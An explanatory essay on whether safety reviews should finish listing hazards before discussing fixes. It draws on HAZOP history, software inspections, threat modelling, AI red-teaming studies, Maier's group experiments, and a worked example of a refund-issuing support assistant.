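# Finding Hazards Before Fixing Them in AI Safety Reviews and Red-Team Sessions

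## Hazards, fixes and the sessions that look for them

Hazard identification is the step in safety work where people list what could go wrong with a system, and how, before anyone rates the hazards or decides what to do about them. Chemical engineers have done this in organised meetings since the 1960s. Software teams inspect one another's code and hold security reviews, and the companies that build AI systems run safety reviews and red-team exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In all of these sessions, when one person names a problem and another thinks of a remedy, the group can either discuss the remedy or keep looking for problems. That choice may affect how many problems the group finds.

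### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that, in some plausible circumstances, leads to harm. One example is a storage tank holding more flammable liquid than its design allows. A cause is whatever brings the system into that state, such as a level gauge stuck at the halfway mark. Harm is the resulting injury or damage, as when the liquid spills over, meets a spark and burns a worker. A safeguard is something already in place that makes the hazard less likely or limits its harm, such as a high-level alarm. A mitigation, or fix, is any change people make to remove a hazard, make it less likely or limit its harm. If an engineer adds a second gauge that shuts the inlet valve, that is a mitigation, and at the next review the gauge will count as a safeguard.

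Published definitions of "hazard" differ slightly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm". That includes the liquid itself, even in a half-empty tank. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines it as "any event or activity" with the potential to cause harm, which would include the spill. ISO/IEC have a separate term, "hazardous event", for that. These differences affect how many hazards a reviewer counts. One reviewer may list a single hazard (an overfull tank) where another lists three (the liquid, the overfilling and the spark), so the length of two teams' lists is a poor guide to which team looked harder.

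Definitions of harm also vary. ISO/IEC limit it to people's health, property and the environment, while the AI survey adds social disruption. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), says that safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm too. It also says that it matters who decides which types of hazard to assess.

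### Finding, rating and treating

Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The overfull tank is a hazard, and "it will probably burn somebody once in a thousand years" is a statement of risk. In the procedure recommended in the ISO/IEC guide, a team works out who will use a product, what they will use it for and what misuse it can reasonably foresee. It identifies each hazard over the product's life, from installation to disposal. Then it estimates and evaluates the risk, and if a risk is not tolerable, reduces it until it is. In the guide's order of preference, the team first changes the design, then adds guards and protective devices, then gives users information, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions.

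Frameworks divide the work at different points. ISO/IEC's term "risk analysis" covers both finding hazards and estimating risk, so a team can truthfully report a risk analysis in which it spent nearly all its time on the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has one stage for identification, another for analysis and evaluation, and a third for mitigation, with governance connecting them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also keeps identification separate. Identification usually produces a risk register, a list of the risks a team has found. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to show the search's scope and assumptions, the methods used and later changes to the list. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether the team considered and dismissed a missing item or never thought of it.

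In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns likelihoods and severities to those steps. They argue that each needs the other and that most existing work on AI treats them separately. They say published estimates mostly measure a model's capabilities. A capability is a source of risk, but a score for it doesn't show who might be hurt or how.

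A team can find hazards before fixing them in two ways. It can list every hazard it can think of before rating or fixing any, or it can take one hazard through to a remedy before looking for the next. The wording of the ISO/IEC guide fits both, since it calls for an iterative process "for each hazard". Either way, every fix is a reason to look for hazards again because, according to the guide, a measure against one risk can create another that is also intolerable.

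### Three kinds of session

The structured hazard review is the oldest of the three, and its best-known form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The British chemical company ICI laid the basis for it in 1963. Haugen and Rausand's lecture notes, *Risk Assessment*, describe who usually takes part. A leader, who should have no responsibility for the process under review, defines the scope, picks the team and chairs the meetings. A secretary keeps the record. For a process plant, the members might be a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer. An operator, a maintenance engineer or a supplier's representative may join them.

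The team examines a description of the plant: flow diagrams, piping and instrumentation drawings, data sheets and operating instructions. It divides the plant into sections and then into nodes (single vessels, pumps or lines), and states how each node is supposed to behave. Then it works through a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to think of ways the node could deviate from that behaviour. *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a teaching text, calls this methodical brainstorming, in which the quantity of ideas matters and nobody should criticise so sharply that others stop offering them. Haugen and Rausand recommend limiting each session to two hours.

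The team records its work on a worksheet, where each entry has a guide word, a deviation, possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards, any action the team requires and the person responsible for it. So even this orderly method records remedies alongside problems. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, also covers follow-up, and its worked examples extend beyond chemical plants to an automatic train protection system and emergency planning.

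Software development has two meetings of this type. One is the software inspection, in which a few colleagues closely read a requirements document, a design or some source code, usually both before and during the meeting. A moderator runs the session, the author of the work attends, and the others are typically programmers, designers or testers who know the surrounding system. They produce a list of defects, normally with the location of each and some indication of how serious it is. A defect is a departure from what the document or code should be, and it isn't necessarily a hazard. A misleading comment in the code, for example, may never hurt anyone. A program can also do exactly what its specification requires and still be hazardous, because the specification itself is dangerous. Evidence from inspections therefore applies to hazard reviews by analogy, and the analogy is closest when people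 in both are reading a design and trying to notice what is wrong with it.

A threat-modelling meeting is the security counterpart. The system's designers and builders attend, often with a security specialist, and generally work from a diagram showing its components, the data that moves between them and where data from untrusted sources enters. They ask what an attacker could do and what to do about it, and produce a list of threats, commonly with a planned response to each. Touzet and colleagues define threat modelling by the presence of an adversary who intends harm somewhere on the path from hazard to harm. In that respect it is narrower than hazard analysis, which also covers unintended faults such as a leaky gauge. AI developers have adopted threat modelling, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta and Anthropic as examples.

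In an AI red-team exercise, participants get the system or a working version of it and try to make it do something harmful. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) looked at six publicly reported exercises and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts in fields such as national security or medicine, crowds recruited online or at a live event, and language models set to attack other language models. Crowd workers had limited time and could reach the model only through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. Experts had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes got a version of the model without its safety guardrails.

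In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 instances of red-teaming, 38 manual and the rest automated. Exercises ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions covered any harmful behaviour, and others covered only one area, such as cybersecurity. They conclude that instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can find, which means coverage is partly decided before the first attack.

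The basic record of a red-team exercise shows what the tester typed in each attempt, what the system did and whether the tester or a judge counted the result as harmful. Some organisers add a submission template and others accept free-form reports. Much of this never becomes public. Only three of the six exercises in the 2024 study led to the release of specific harmful examples, though one released a full set of 38,961 attacks. A transcript in which a model gives dangerous medical advice is good evidence that something is wrong, but to identify the hazard, somebody still has to work out what state of the system produced the advice and where else that state could do damage.

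People disagree about where red-teaming belongs in risk management. The 2026 AI survey places it under risk analysis and evaluation, and places threat modelling under identification. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks from AI* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2023 workshop for UK policymakers. The participants discussed red-teaming as a way to identify risks, but thought it better at assessing known risks than at finding unknown or slow-building ones. They had not measured this, but their opinion suggests some caution about treating a red-team report as a list of everything that could go wrong.

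### Three questions, and why completeness matters

Should a session finish listing hazards before anyone proposes a fix? Under the find-first rule, the group records hazards and looks for fixes later. The alternative is interleaving, in which the group discusses hazards and fixes together, item by item. Proposing fixes is satisfying and takes up meeting time, so it could leave hazards unfound, but it could also make people think harder about how the system works and so notice more hazards. The most detailed methods come from process plants and other engineered systems, which raises the question of how well they carry over to software, and to AI systems whose own developers cannot fully explain their behaviour.

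Completeness, the share of the hazards within scope that a review finds, is the measure for all three. Scope is the set of parts, uses, people and kinds of harm that the review agrees to examine. Completeness matters because all later work starts from the list of hazards found. A colleague can challenge a wrong rating and a test may expose a weak fix, but a hazard that is missing from the list gets no rating and no fix, except by luck. The ISO/IEC guide defines "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", so its definition doesn't cover unrecognised ones.

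The trouble is that nobody can observe completeness directly. Write it as a fraction:

completeness = hazards found within scope ÷ all hazards within scope

A review shows how many hazards the team found, but not how many exist. If the team finds 24 hazards in a system that has 30, it has found 80 per cent of them. If the system has 120, it has found 20 per cent. The list looks the same in both cases, and the team could learn the total only by finding every hazard. Feffer and colleagues say in their 2024 study that it is impossible to understand an AI model's entire risk surface. A short or empty list is just as ambiguous. According to the 2026 AI survey, the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when a red team has little access or few resources.

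Waiting for accidents won't show how many hazards a review missed, because a hazard leads to harm only in some circumstances, and those may take years to arise. Ziosi and colleagues add that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which may favour incidents that attracted public attention. Ready-made lists of risk categories help a team avoid blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues also relay a warning that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness. A team can put something in every category and still miss hazards. Researchers can estimate the missed share indirectly, for instance by comparing what separate reviewers find in the same system.

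### An example system: the refund assistant

The methods are easier to compare on one system. The example here is an online shop's customer-support assistant built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. A customer types a message into a chat window. Ordinary software, called the controller here, then sends the model that message, the conversation so far, and a page of instructions from the shop about its refund policy and tone.

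The model then produces either a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool, which is a piece of conventional software that the controller runs for the model. One tool looks up an order and returns what the customer bought, the price, the delivery status and any earlier refunds. The other issues a refund without a person approving it first. It takes an order number and an amount, sends them to the shop's payment provider and returns either a confirmation or an error. The controller passes each tool's result back to the model, which can then write a reply or request another tool.

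The controller writes every message, lookup and refund to a log. A human supervisor sees that log once a day and can rewrite the instructions or switch off the refund tool.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Controller | Messages in the chat window |
| Controller | Language model | Shop's instructions, conversation so far, results from tools |
| Language model | Controller | A reply, or a request to use a tool |
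| Controller | Customer | The model's replies |
| Controller | Order lookup tool | Order number |
| Order lookup tool | Controller | Goods, price, delivery status, earlier refunds |
| Controller | Refund tool | Order number and amount |
| Refund tool | Payment provider | Payment instruction |
| Payment provider | Refund tool | Confirmation or error |
| Refund tool | Controller | Confirmation or error |
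| Controller | Supervisor | Daily log of messages, lookups and refunds |
| Supervisor | Controller | New instructions, or an order to switch off the refund tool |

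## The rule that finding comes before fixing, and the arguments about it

Many manuals tell review teams to find problems before solving them, but the rule differs between manuals. Some divide a project into stages, with identification before treatment. Others explain what to do in a meeting when someone points out a problem and a colleague immediately suggests a fix. A team can follow one of these rules and ignore the other.

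### From alternatives to deviations

HAZOP grew out of a technique for improving designs. In the early 1960s, managers at ICI liked to use "critical examination", a set of questions from method study (the systematic analysis of how people do a job). The questioner asks what a step achieves, why people do it that way and what would work instead, so the usual result is a list of alternatives. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of an ICI safety adviser, credits production manager Ken Gee with trying the technique on the design of a new phenol plant.

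*Safety first* (SCI, 2016) reports that a team of three met three days a week for four months to study one design. They started with a critical examination of the whole process, then looked for ways the plant could deviate from its design and what would result. They found many hazards and operating problems that, in Kletz's view, nobody would otherwise have foreseen.

The new question changed what the meeting produced. For a pipe that feeds a reactor, asking "How else could we get the liquid there?" prompts people to suggest alternatives, such as a different pump or a tank on a higher floor, while asking "What happens if there is no flow?" prompts them to look for problems.

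Sources differ on when the method began. Rausand (2005) and Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, put the start in 1963. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, puts it in 1964 and says that ICI first tried the fully developed method in 1968, on a boiler plant. The writers may only be counting different events as the beginning. The Institution of Chemical Engineers ran the first course for people outside ICI in 1974, with ICI tutors, shortly after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. SCI reports that the course was fully booked.

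### Checking a design without redesigning it

In a 2021 letter to a trade journal, F. E. Staible described a HAZOP as "not a design activity, but rather a design check". Andrew Sloley took up the point in Chemical Processing's *Use HAZOPs Properly* (2022). He argued that if the team tries to solve a problem in the meeting, everybody has to stay longer, and the people in the room may not be the right ones to solve it. Crawley calls HAZOP an audit exercise and complains that project managers still treat it as a problem-solving one.

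The international standard has relaxed this rule. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) compares the wording. In the 2001 edition, "solutions to identified problems are not a primary objective", and the team recorded any it thought of for the designers to consider. In the 2016 edition, developing remedies still isn't a primary objective, but "recommendations should be made where appropriate". IEC also deleted an instruction to record each problem for later assessment and resolution. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, considers the new wording consistent with what process companies already do.

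In Australia, the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) were firmer about the meeting itself. They state that the main aim is to find problems that need solving, and that a team that can't solve one should carry on and return to it at a later date. But they also have the team consider corrective action for each deviation before moving on to the next. The team records any agreed change in the minutes and, where appropriate, marks it on the drawing in red pen.

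HAZOP isn't strictly find-first, because the team decides whether each problem needs action, and who will work out that action, while it still has most of the plant to examine. The rule only forbids a long search for the remedy.

In *Common Mistakes When Conducting a HAZOP and How to Avoid Them*, Trujillo, Kessler and Gaither count solving problems during the study as a mistake unless the solution is clear and easy. They also count vague recommendations as a mistake, and would rather a team wrote "install a pressure gauge and transmitter" on a named pipe than "further study". But a team can't write the specific recommendation until it has settled on the gauge. A team can follow both pieces of advice only if the remedy is obvious, or if it gives a hard problem to a named person with an instruction such as "investigate", which Trujillo and colleagues also allow.

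### Fagan's rule for software inspections

Software engineers got a stricter version of the rule in 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described how programmers at IBM should inspect one another's work. One participant paraphrases the design aloud while the others look for errors. The group pursues a question only until it recognises an error, then the moderator records the error and the inspection continues. If the solution is obvious, the team notes it, but "no specific solution hunting is to take place during inspection". Fagan reasoned that a team is most effective with "only one objective at a time".

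Fagan also set aside a separate stage for fixes. His procedure has an overview, individual preparation, the inspection meeting, rework and follow-up. During rework, the designer or programmer resolves everything in the inspection report, and the moderator then checks that nothing remains open. If the rework changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team meets again to inspect all of it. Fagan limited each session to two hours because most teams get worse at detecting errors after that and recover only after doing something else for a while.

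Fagan reported good results from inspections, but they don't show how much the ban on solution hunting contributed. In one comparison, inspected code had 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing than code checked in walk-throughs, a looser kind of group review. The inspections also had assigned roles, lists of common errors to look for and a compulsory follow-up, and any of these could account for the difference.

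Most of the HAZOP advice rests on experience too. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, says he is drawing on his own. Such writers have watched many more meetings than most researchers have, so they are worth listening to on how meetings go wrong. But they didn't run the same review with and without the rule, so they can't say how many hazards would be missed without it.

### Separate stages and separate meetings

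ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk identification and risk treatment as separate processes. Identification is "finding, recognizing and describing risks", in the wording that Primatech quotes, and treatment is modifying them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for companies that develop large AI models, also separates the two, with one commitment on identifying systemic risks and others on mitigating them.

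Threat modellers work from four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, quoted in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024). A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it is going to do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Asking what can go wrong comes before asking what to do about it, but the list allows a team to answer both questions for one threat before considering another. The 13 security staff whom Verreydt and colleagues interviewed at seven large organisations often described threat modelling as finding threats combined with thinking about countermeasures.

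These rules cover the stages of a process, while Fagan's covers conduct within a meeting. The difference matters when a team plans its week. Suppose the online shop reviews its refund assistant. The team could list hazards on Monday and choose treatments on Tuesday, or it could spend both days taking one hazard at a time from discovery to remedy. Either way, it could write a report with one chapter on hazards and another on treatments. Both reports would satisfy a standard that asks for separate identification, and a reader couldn't tell from the chapters which way the team had worked.

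The team might also do the opposite, banning talk of fixes in each of ten weekly meetings while programmers change the assistant between them. Every meeting would then be find-first, but the project as a whole would alternate between finding and fixing. So the agreement among standards that identification is a distinct step doesn't settle how people should behave in meetings. An organisation needs a separate step mainly so that it can check that somebody identified the hazards. The case for not discussing fixes in a meeting depends on how people think and use their time in a group.

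### How fixing could crowd out finding

The simplest argument is about time. Suppose a team has a two-hour session and 40 prompts to get through, each a guide word applied to one part of the system. At three minutes a prompt, it finishes exactly on time. Now suppose that one prompt in four starts a five-minute discussion of fixes:

prompts covered = session time ÷ (minutes per prompt + share that start a discussion × minutes per discussion)

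120 ÷ (3 + 0.25 × 5) = 120 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 28

In this made-up example, the team covers about 28 prompts and never reaches the other 12. A few short conversations can leave nearly a third of a review undone.

The loss also falls mostly on the prompts at the end of the agenda. If the shop's team spread its 40 prompts evenly over the twelve rows in the table of the refund assistant's messages and worked from top to bottom, it would stop somewhere in the ninth row. It might have spent 35 minutes on refund limits and warning messages without asking what happens if the payment provider pays a refund but the controller never receives the confirmation. In that case the model might request the refund again, and the customer would get the money twice.

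All this assumes a fixed finishing time. If the team could stay until it had covered every prompt, it would need 170 minutes instead of 120, but the extra 50 would produce some fixes, which somebody has to spend time on eventually. But Feltoe says that lack of time is a frequent problem in HAZOPs, because the leader often has to accept a schedule set by others and engineers may have flights to catch. A team that does stay on also faces the tiredness that led Fagan to stop at two hours.

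Real discussions can also last much longer than five minutes. Sloley describes a set of HAZOP meetings for a biofuels plant that took 18 weeks. About six weeks in, a newly arrived engineer announced that the interlocks, which automatically prevent unsafe operations, didn't meet company standards. The debate that followed lasted about a month. It shows how hard it can be to set aside a design question once somebody has raised it. It isn't an example of a team lingering over a hazard it had just found, though, since Sloley's complaint was that the company should have settled its standards before the HAZOP began.

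Time would matter less if a team could discuss fixes and then go back to looking for hazards with an open mind, but several writers doubt that it can. Wheeler, in a programming tutorial, warns that a group may settle on an obvious solution that isn't quite correct, and would leave the problem to the original author, who can consider it carefully. Someone who has proposed a fix in front of colleagues and heard them praise it also has a reason to defend it. The psychologist Norman Maier tested part of this idea directly, in experiments on whether groups do better when they hold back solutions.

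In *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?*, a newsletter for ICI staff, Kletz (1976) compared engineers to the White Knight in *Through the Looking-Glass*. The Knight carries his box upside down to keep the rain out and doesn't notice that his sandwiches have fallen out. Kletz wrote that people who are pleased with a solution "do not search diligently for all the consequences".

His example was a tank of refrigerated ethylene, a flammable gas at ordinary temperatures, with a relief valve that released gas through a tall vent stack. After finishing the design, the engineers realised that on a still day cold gas might sink to the ground and catch fire. Somebody suggested blowing steam up the stack to disperse the gas, and the others agreed. The cold gas froze water from the condensing steam, and the ice blocked the stack. Pressure rose until the tank ruptured. The rupture was small and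 the ethylene didn't ignite, but the tank burst because the team had stopped asking questions once it had a solution.

A hazard can look resolved once someone proposes a fix, even if nobody has built it. Say a reviewer points out that the refund assistant could pay a customer who never returned the goods, and a colleague suggests a £50 limit on automatic refunds. The secretary writes "add limit" beside the hazard, and the team moves on without asking whether a customer could get several £40 refunds.

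Existing safeguards have the same effect. Feltoe describes design engineers who answer every deviation with a reason why it can't happen. He would have them help identify the hazards as if the safeguards had failed, and only then assess the safeguards. Lihou (1990) warned of a related design habit, routinely adding protective systems without considering how severe the control failures would be.

People may also keep quiet about hazards that have no ready fix. If every entry on the worksheet needs an action and an owner, a participant who says "the model sometimes invents a refund policy, and I don't know how to stop it" gives the group an unpleasant job. Feltoe reports that managers, too, may press a team not to review something because there is no money to fix what the team finds. He tells leaders to resist this pressure, and cites Kletz's view that it's unacceptable to avoid looking for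 problems because we may not like them. It's harder to tell how often people censor themselves in this way, since hazards nobody mentions don't appear in the minutes.

Finally, each agreed fix changes the design under review. If the team adds a valve at eleven o'clock, its conclusions from ten o'clock may no longer hold. If the shop decides that a supervisor must approve large refunds, the assistant gains a message that isn't in the table and new ways to fail: the supervisor might be asleep, or might approve everything without reading it. In the 2001 edition of its standard, IEC warned that many accidents had happened because small local modifications had unforeseen effects elsewhere. The Flixborough explosion, which killed 28 people, happened after a temporary bypass pipe failed. According to Kletz, the men who built it didn't know how to design such a pipe and didn't realise it needed special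 design.

### The case for discussing fixes at once

Feltoe recommends the rule but gives a good reason for breaking it. The members of a HAZOP team rarely meet, and some will never meet again, yet together they are the ideal group to solve the problem they have just found. An operator may know that nobody can reach a certain valve in winter, while the instrument engineer knows which sensor would make the valve unnecessary. If the action is assigned to a third person after the meeting, that person has to reconstruct what both of them knew.

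Staible and Sloley think a HAZOP team may well be the wrong group to devise a remedy. Both views can be right, depending on what the remedy requires. If it requires the combined knowledge of the people present, sending them away wastes that knowledge. If it requires a calculation, Trujillo and colleagues have the stronger argument, and one qualified person should do it in a quiet office so that the other six don't have to watch.

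Working through a remedy can also uncover hazards. If the team discusses the £50 limit for a few minutes, a programmer may mention that the refund tool receives only an order number and an amount. It doesn't receive the total that the shop has already refunded on that order, so it can't enforce a limit on the total by itself. The team then knows about both a constraint on the fix and a way for a customer to collect more than the price of the goods. It might or might not have found the hazard later under a guide word such as "more".

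The ethylene accident could support the same argument. The engineers didn't consider that steam in a cold stack turns into water and then into ice. They might have realized this if they had spent five more minutes looking for ways the proposed fix could fail. Whether discussing fixes helps the search for hazards may therefore depend on what people do with the proposal. Asking how a fix could fail is still part of the search, but comparing prices from two suppliers of refund software is not.

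The time calculation gives a rough test. A five-minute discussion takes as long as one and two-thirds prompts. If every second prompt turns up a new hazard, the team has to find about five new hazards in every six discussions to match what it would have found by keeping to the list. Ordinary talk about fixes seems unlikely to turn up that many, though it might on a system that the team understands poorly, where an argument about one remedy can teach people how several parts fit together. The test counts all hazards equally, so one very serious discovery could justify a discussion that fails it.

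Miller and Lakhani offer another case in which thinking about remedies keeps a team from dismissing a hazard. They consider a compressor that vibrates so violently that gas escapes, though nobody can name a cause. A team that insists on a cause may dismiss the scenario as too unlikely to discuss. Miller and Lakhani suggest assuming that the leak happens and asking how people would detect it and limit the harm. The team then considers vibration sensors and gas detectors, and the scenario stays in the record.

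Some hazards need action before the review is finished. Kletz describes a Sunday morning in 1972 when people at a chemical plant saw vapour escaping from a large vessel that carried a flammable stream at about 400°C. They shut the plant down immediately, removed the insulation, found a small hole, and examined the whole vessel and its pipework for similar damage. On Wednesday they met and decided to put in a temporary bypass pipe, which the drawing office designed properly. The plant restarted eight days after the discovery. The urgent action did only enough to make the plant safe, and they searched for further damage before choosing a repair. A team that finds its refund assistant paying out money to strangers could do the same by switching off the refund tool and then continuing the review.

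Another worry is that a problem put off until after the meeting may never be fixed. Crawley sees some evidence that companies regard a HAZOP as a necessary evil and then overlook the resulting actions. Verreydt and colleagues heard much the same about threat models, where follow-up was mostly ad hoc and depended on the team and the priorities of whoever was in charge of the product. If nobody will return to the list, a mediocre fix agreed in the meeting may protect people better than a complete record of hazards. This is a strong reason to appoint somebody to follow up, as Fagan did with his moderators. It is a reason to mix finding and fixing only where an organisation can't or won't appoint anyone.

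### Compromises

Few of these writers would forbid all mention of a remedy, and Fagan, Feltoe, and Trujillo and colleagues all allow obvious ones. Noting a remedy takes little time. If one prompt in four leads to a 30-second note instead of a five-minute discussion, the team covers 38 of its 40 prompts. A note also lets the person who had the idea stop worrying about forgetting it.

A solution can seem obvious and still be wrong, as steam in the vent stack did. Feltoe's test is that the solution is obvious and the whole team agrees on it, but the ethylene designers might have passed that test as well. It's safer to record the remedy as a suggestion and leave the hazard open. A team can list suggestions separately and keep them off the hazard worksheet until somebody has examined them. The 2001 IEC wording comes close to this, since it treats any solutions from the meeting as material for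 the designers to consider.

The leader still has to notice when a useful clarification has turned into problem solving. Feltoe says this happens easily, because the team has to discuss a problem to define it. For example, "Could the operator see the alarm from there?" helps establish whether there is a hazard, while "Could we move the alarm?" starts on the remedy. In practice the leader may hear both questions together, and one who applies the rule rigidly might cut off the first along with the second.

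Another option is to hold a session for solutions soon afterwards with the same people. Wheeler mentions a "third hour" for this, and also suggests emailing ideas to the author or discussing them one to one. A third hour addresses Feltoe's point about experts who seldom meet, if the organiser books it before they travel. It takes more of their time, and by then they are tired. But they can see the whole list, so they may notice that one change deals with several hazards or that a fix for one would make another worse.

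Somebody has to check the fixes for new hazards, whoever designs them. Trujillo and colleagues send every recommended change through the site's management-of-change procedure, a formal check on modifications, because incidents triggered by changes made for safety are not uncommon. Miller and Lakhani ask for a separate scenario on where each relief device discharges, since a valve that protects a vessel can release hot gas beside a walkway. The 2016 IEC standard allows a team to carry out its initial HAZOP in steps and incorporate design changes as it goes, but the completed study has to match the final design. The team should also re-examine a finished part if a change elsewhere makes that necessary.

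Kletz describes a plant where this second look helped. The start-up team knew that modifications could have unexpected results and had tried to check each one as they made it. A year later, a fresh review of the plant's pressure-relief arrangements found twelve places where the original assumptions no longer held. For example, an added inlet pipe had made one relief valve too small, and a new isolation valve could cut a vessel off from its protection. A few of the twelve had other causes, such as a pump that was stronger than its specification and two valves that had corroded. The plant staff decided to repeat the review after another year.

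## Experiments on delaying solutions and on working in groups

Psychologists have tested versions of the find-first rule on small groups since the 1950s, and software researchers have tested whether reviewers need to meet. These researchers compared groups working under different instructions, which the writers of review manuals mostly didn't do. But the researchers counted good solutions, ideas or software defects rather than hazards, so their results apply to hazard reviews only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

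### Maier's instruction

Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, gave problem-solving groups a rule: "Do not propose solutions until the problem has been discussed as thoroughly as possible". The psychologist Robyn Dawes described the rule in his book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*. According to Dawes, people start proposing solutions as soon as a group faces a problem. The group then discusses the merits of those proposals, the people who made them get attached to them, and nobody suggests anything better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quoted Dawes at length in *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences that introduced the rule to readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

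Maier demonstrated the rule with a role play. Three workers on an assembly line rotate among three jobs that need different levels of ability. The most able worker is also the most dominant, and he wants to rotate because he gets bored. The least able worker knows that he does the harder jobs less well than the others, but he goes along with it because the most able worker wants it. An efficiency expert says that output could rise by 20 per cent if they stopped rotating and the most able worker did the hardest job and the least able did the easiest. The three workers and a foreman then discuss the recommendation.

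Groups without the rule immediately began arguing over whether productivity mattered more than the workers' autonomy. Groups with the rule were much more likely to reach a compromise in which the two abler workers rotate and the least able stays on the easiest job. That raises output by 19 per cent. The company gives up one percentage point, two workers keep some variety, and the third no longer has to do jobs he does badly.

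Dawes doesn't say how many groups took part or how often each kind found the compromise. He limits his confident claim to problems with objectively good solutions, and this role play has one built in. He also used the rule with groups he led, especially on tough problems. He says only that it "appears to foster better solutions", and admits that he had no objective way to judge those groups' work.

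In the role play, the group can see the compromise more easily once it knows who wants to rotate and why. A hazard review is similar in this respect, since a team reviewing the refund assistant does better once it knows that the refund tool never receives the total already refunded. But Maier tested whether groups reached a good solution, and a group could have done that after noticing one important fact and missing ten others.

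Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people often settle on an answer before they realise they have. He cites a study in which 24 people predicted which of two options they would choose. On average they gave their likelier choice a probability of 66 per cent, so about eight should have chosen the other option, but only one did. A reviewer who says that a £50 refund limit is "just a suggestion" may likewise have already decided on it. However, the study concerned choices between two options, and a reviewer who is set on a refund limit can still notice an unrelated hazard.

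### How a solution gathers support

Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, describes a measure that he and his colleague Hoffman developed to follow a solution through a discussion. They recorded every comment that members of a leaderless group made about it, and then subtracted the critical comments from the favourable ones:

valence = favourable comments − critical comments

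In groups of three or four people, the first solution to reach a valence of 15 became the group's choice about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its quality. Better solutions that came up afterwards were unlikely to be seriously considered. The threshold stayed roughly the same for different problems and slightly different group sizes. Valence doesn't measure how many people support a solution, so one or two talkative people can push a solution past the threshold by themselves.

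Suppose the shop's team makes 19 favourable comments and four critical ones about the £50 limit, giving the limit a valence of 15. A programmer then suggests having the refund tool check how much the shop has already refunded on the order. This would stop a customer from collecting several £40 refunds, which the limit would allow. If the team behaves like Maier's groups, it will probably adopt the limit anyway.

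Maier treats valence as an influence on the outcome, but the 85 per cent figure doesn't prove that. People who already prefer a solution tend to speak well of it, so the favourable comments could reflect a decision the group had already mostly made. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to add favourable comments, perhaps by planting an actor in some groups, and see whether the choice changed.

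Valence also applies more directly to choosing a fix than to finding hazards. Maier's groups had to settle on one solution, so the alternatives competed. A hazard worksheet can hold any number of entries, so support for one doesn't exclude another. A popular fix can still end the search for hazards early, as happened with the steam in the ethylene stack.

In another experiment, Maier and Hoffman asked untrained leaders to get a second solution from their groups after the first. The second tended to be better. Maier thought this was because the dominant person had already won the argument over the first solution and so stopped dominating. But the groups had also spent longer on the problem by then, and arguing about the first solution may have taught them something about it. If so, the result partly supports people who want to discuss fixes at once. A review leader could use the same method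 with little effort by asking for more hazards after the team thinks it has run out.

Maier also found that minority opinions had little influence in leaderless groups, even when they were correct. This matters for hazard reviews because a hazard often starts as a minority opinion. For example, only one engineer in the room may have seen a payment provider pay a refund without sending a confirmation. Maier says a leader can protect such a person's chance to speak, but warns that untrained leaders often do the reverse. Simply being appointed leader made people dominate the discussion, and leaders who saw dissenters as troublemakers got fewer innovative solutions than those who saw them as people with ideas.

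In a later experiment, reported in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a personnel selection case with four candidates. They divided the information so that a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. They varied which candidates the members preferred before the discussion, and they too concluded that dissent helps groups make better decisions.

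Some hazards are hidden in the same way. The programmer knows that the refund tool receives only an order number and an amount. A customer-service worker knows that some customers complain about the same order more than once. Neither fact is alarming by itself. The experiment also suggests a limit to Maier's rule, because these preferences existed before anyone spoke. A leader who forbids people to propose solutions can't stop them from arriving with one in mind.

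### When groups ignore the instruction

Maier worked mostly with discussion leaders and wanted to train them to run what he called "developmental" discussions. In these, the leader separates a problem into parts and keeps everyone on the same part, so that one person isn't talking about the goal while another is defending a remedy. Maier cites a 1957 experiment and later work with Hoffman as evidence that systematic discussion improves solutions. He also reports that solutions are better, and people accept them more readily, when a leader separates the stages and delays the group's "solution-mindedness".

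These leaders divided the problem, kept the discussion focused and delayed solutions, and any of those could have helped. Fagan's results from inspections are hard to interpret for the same reason.

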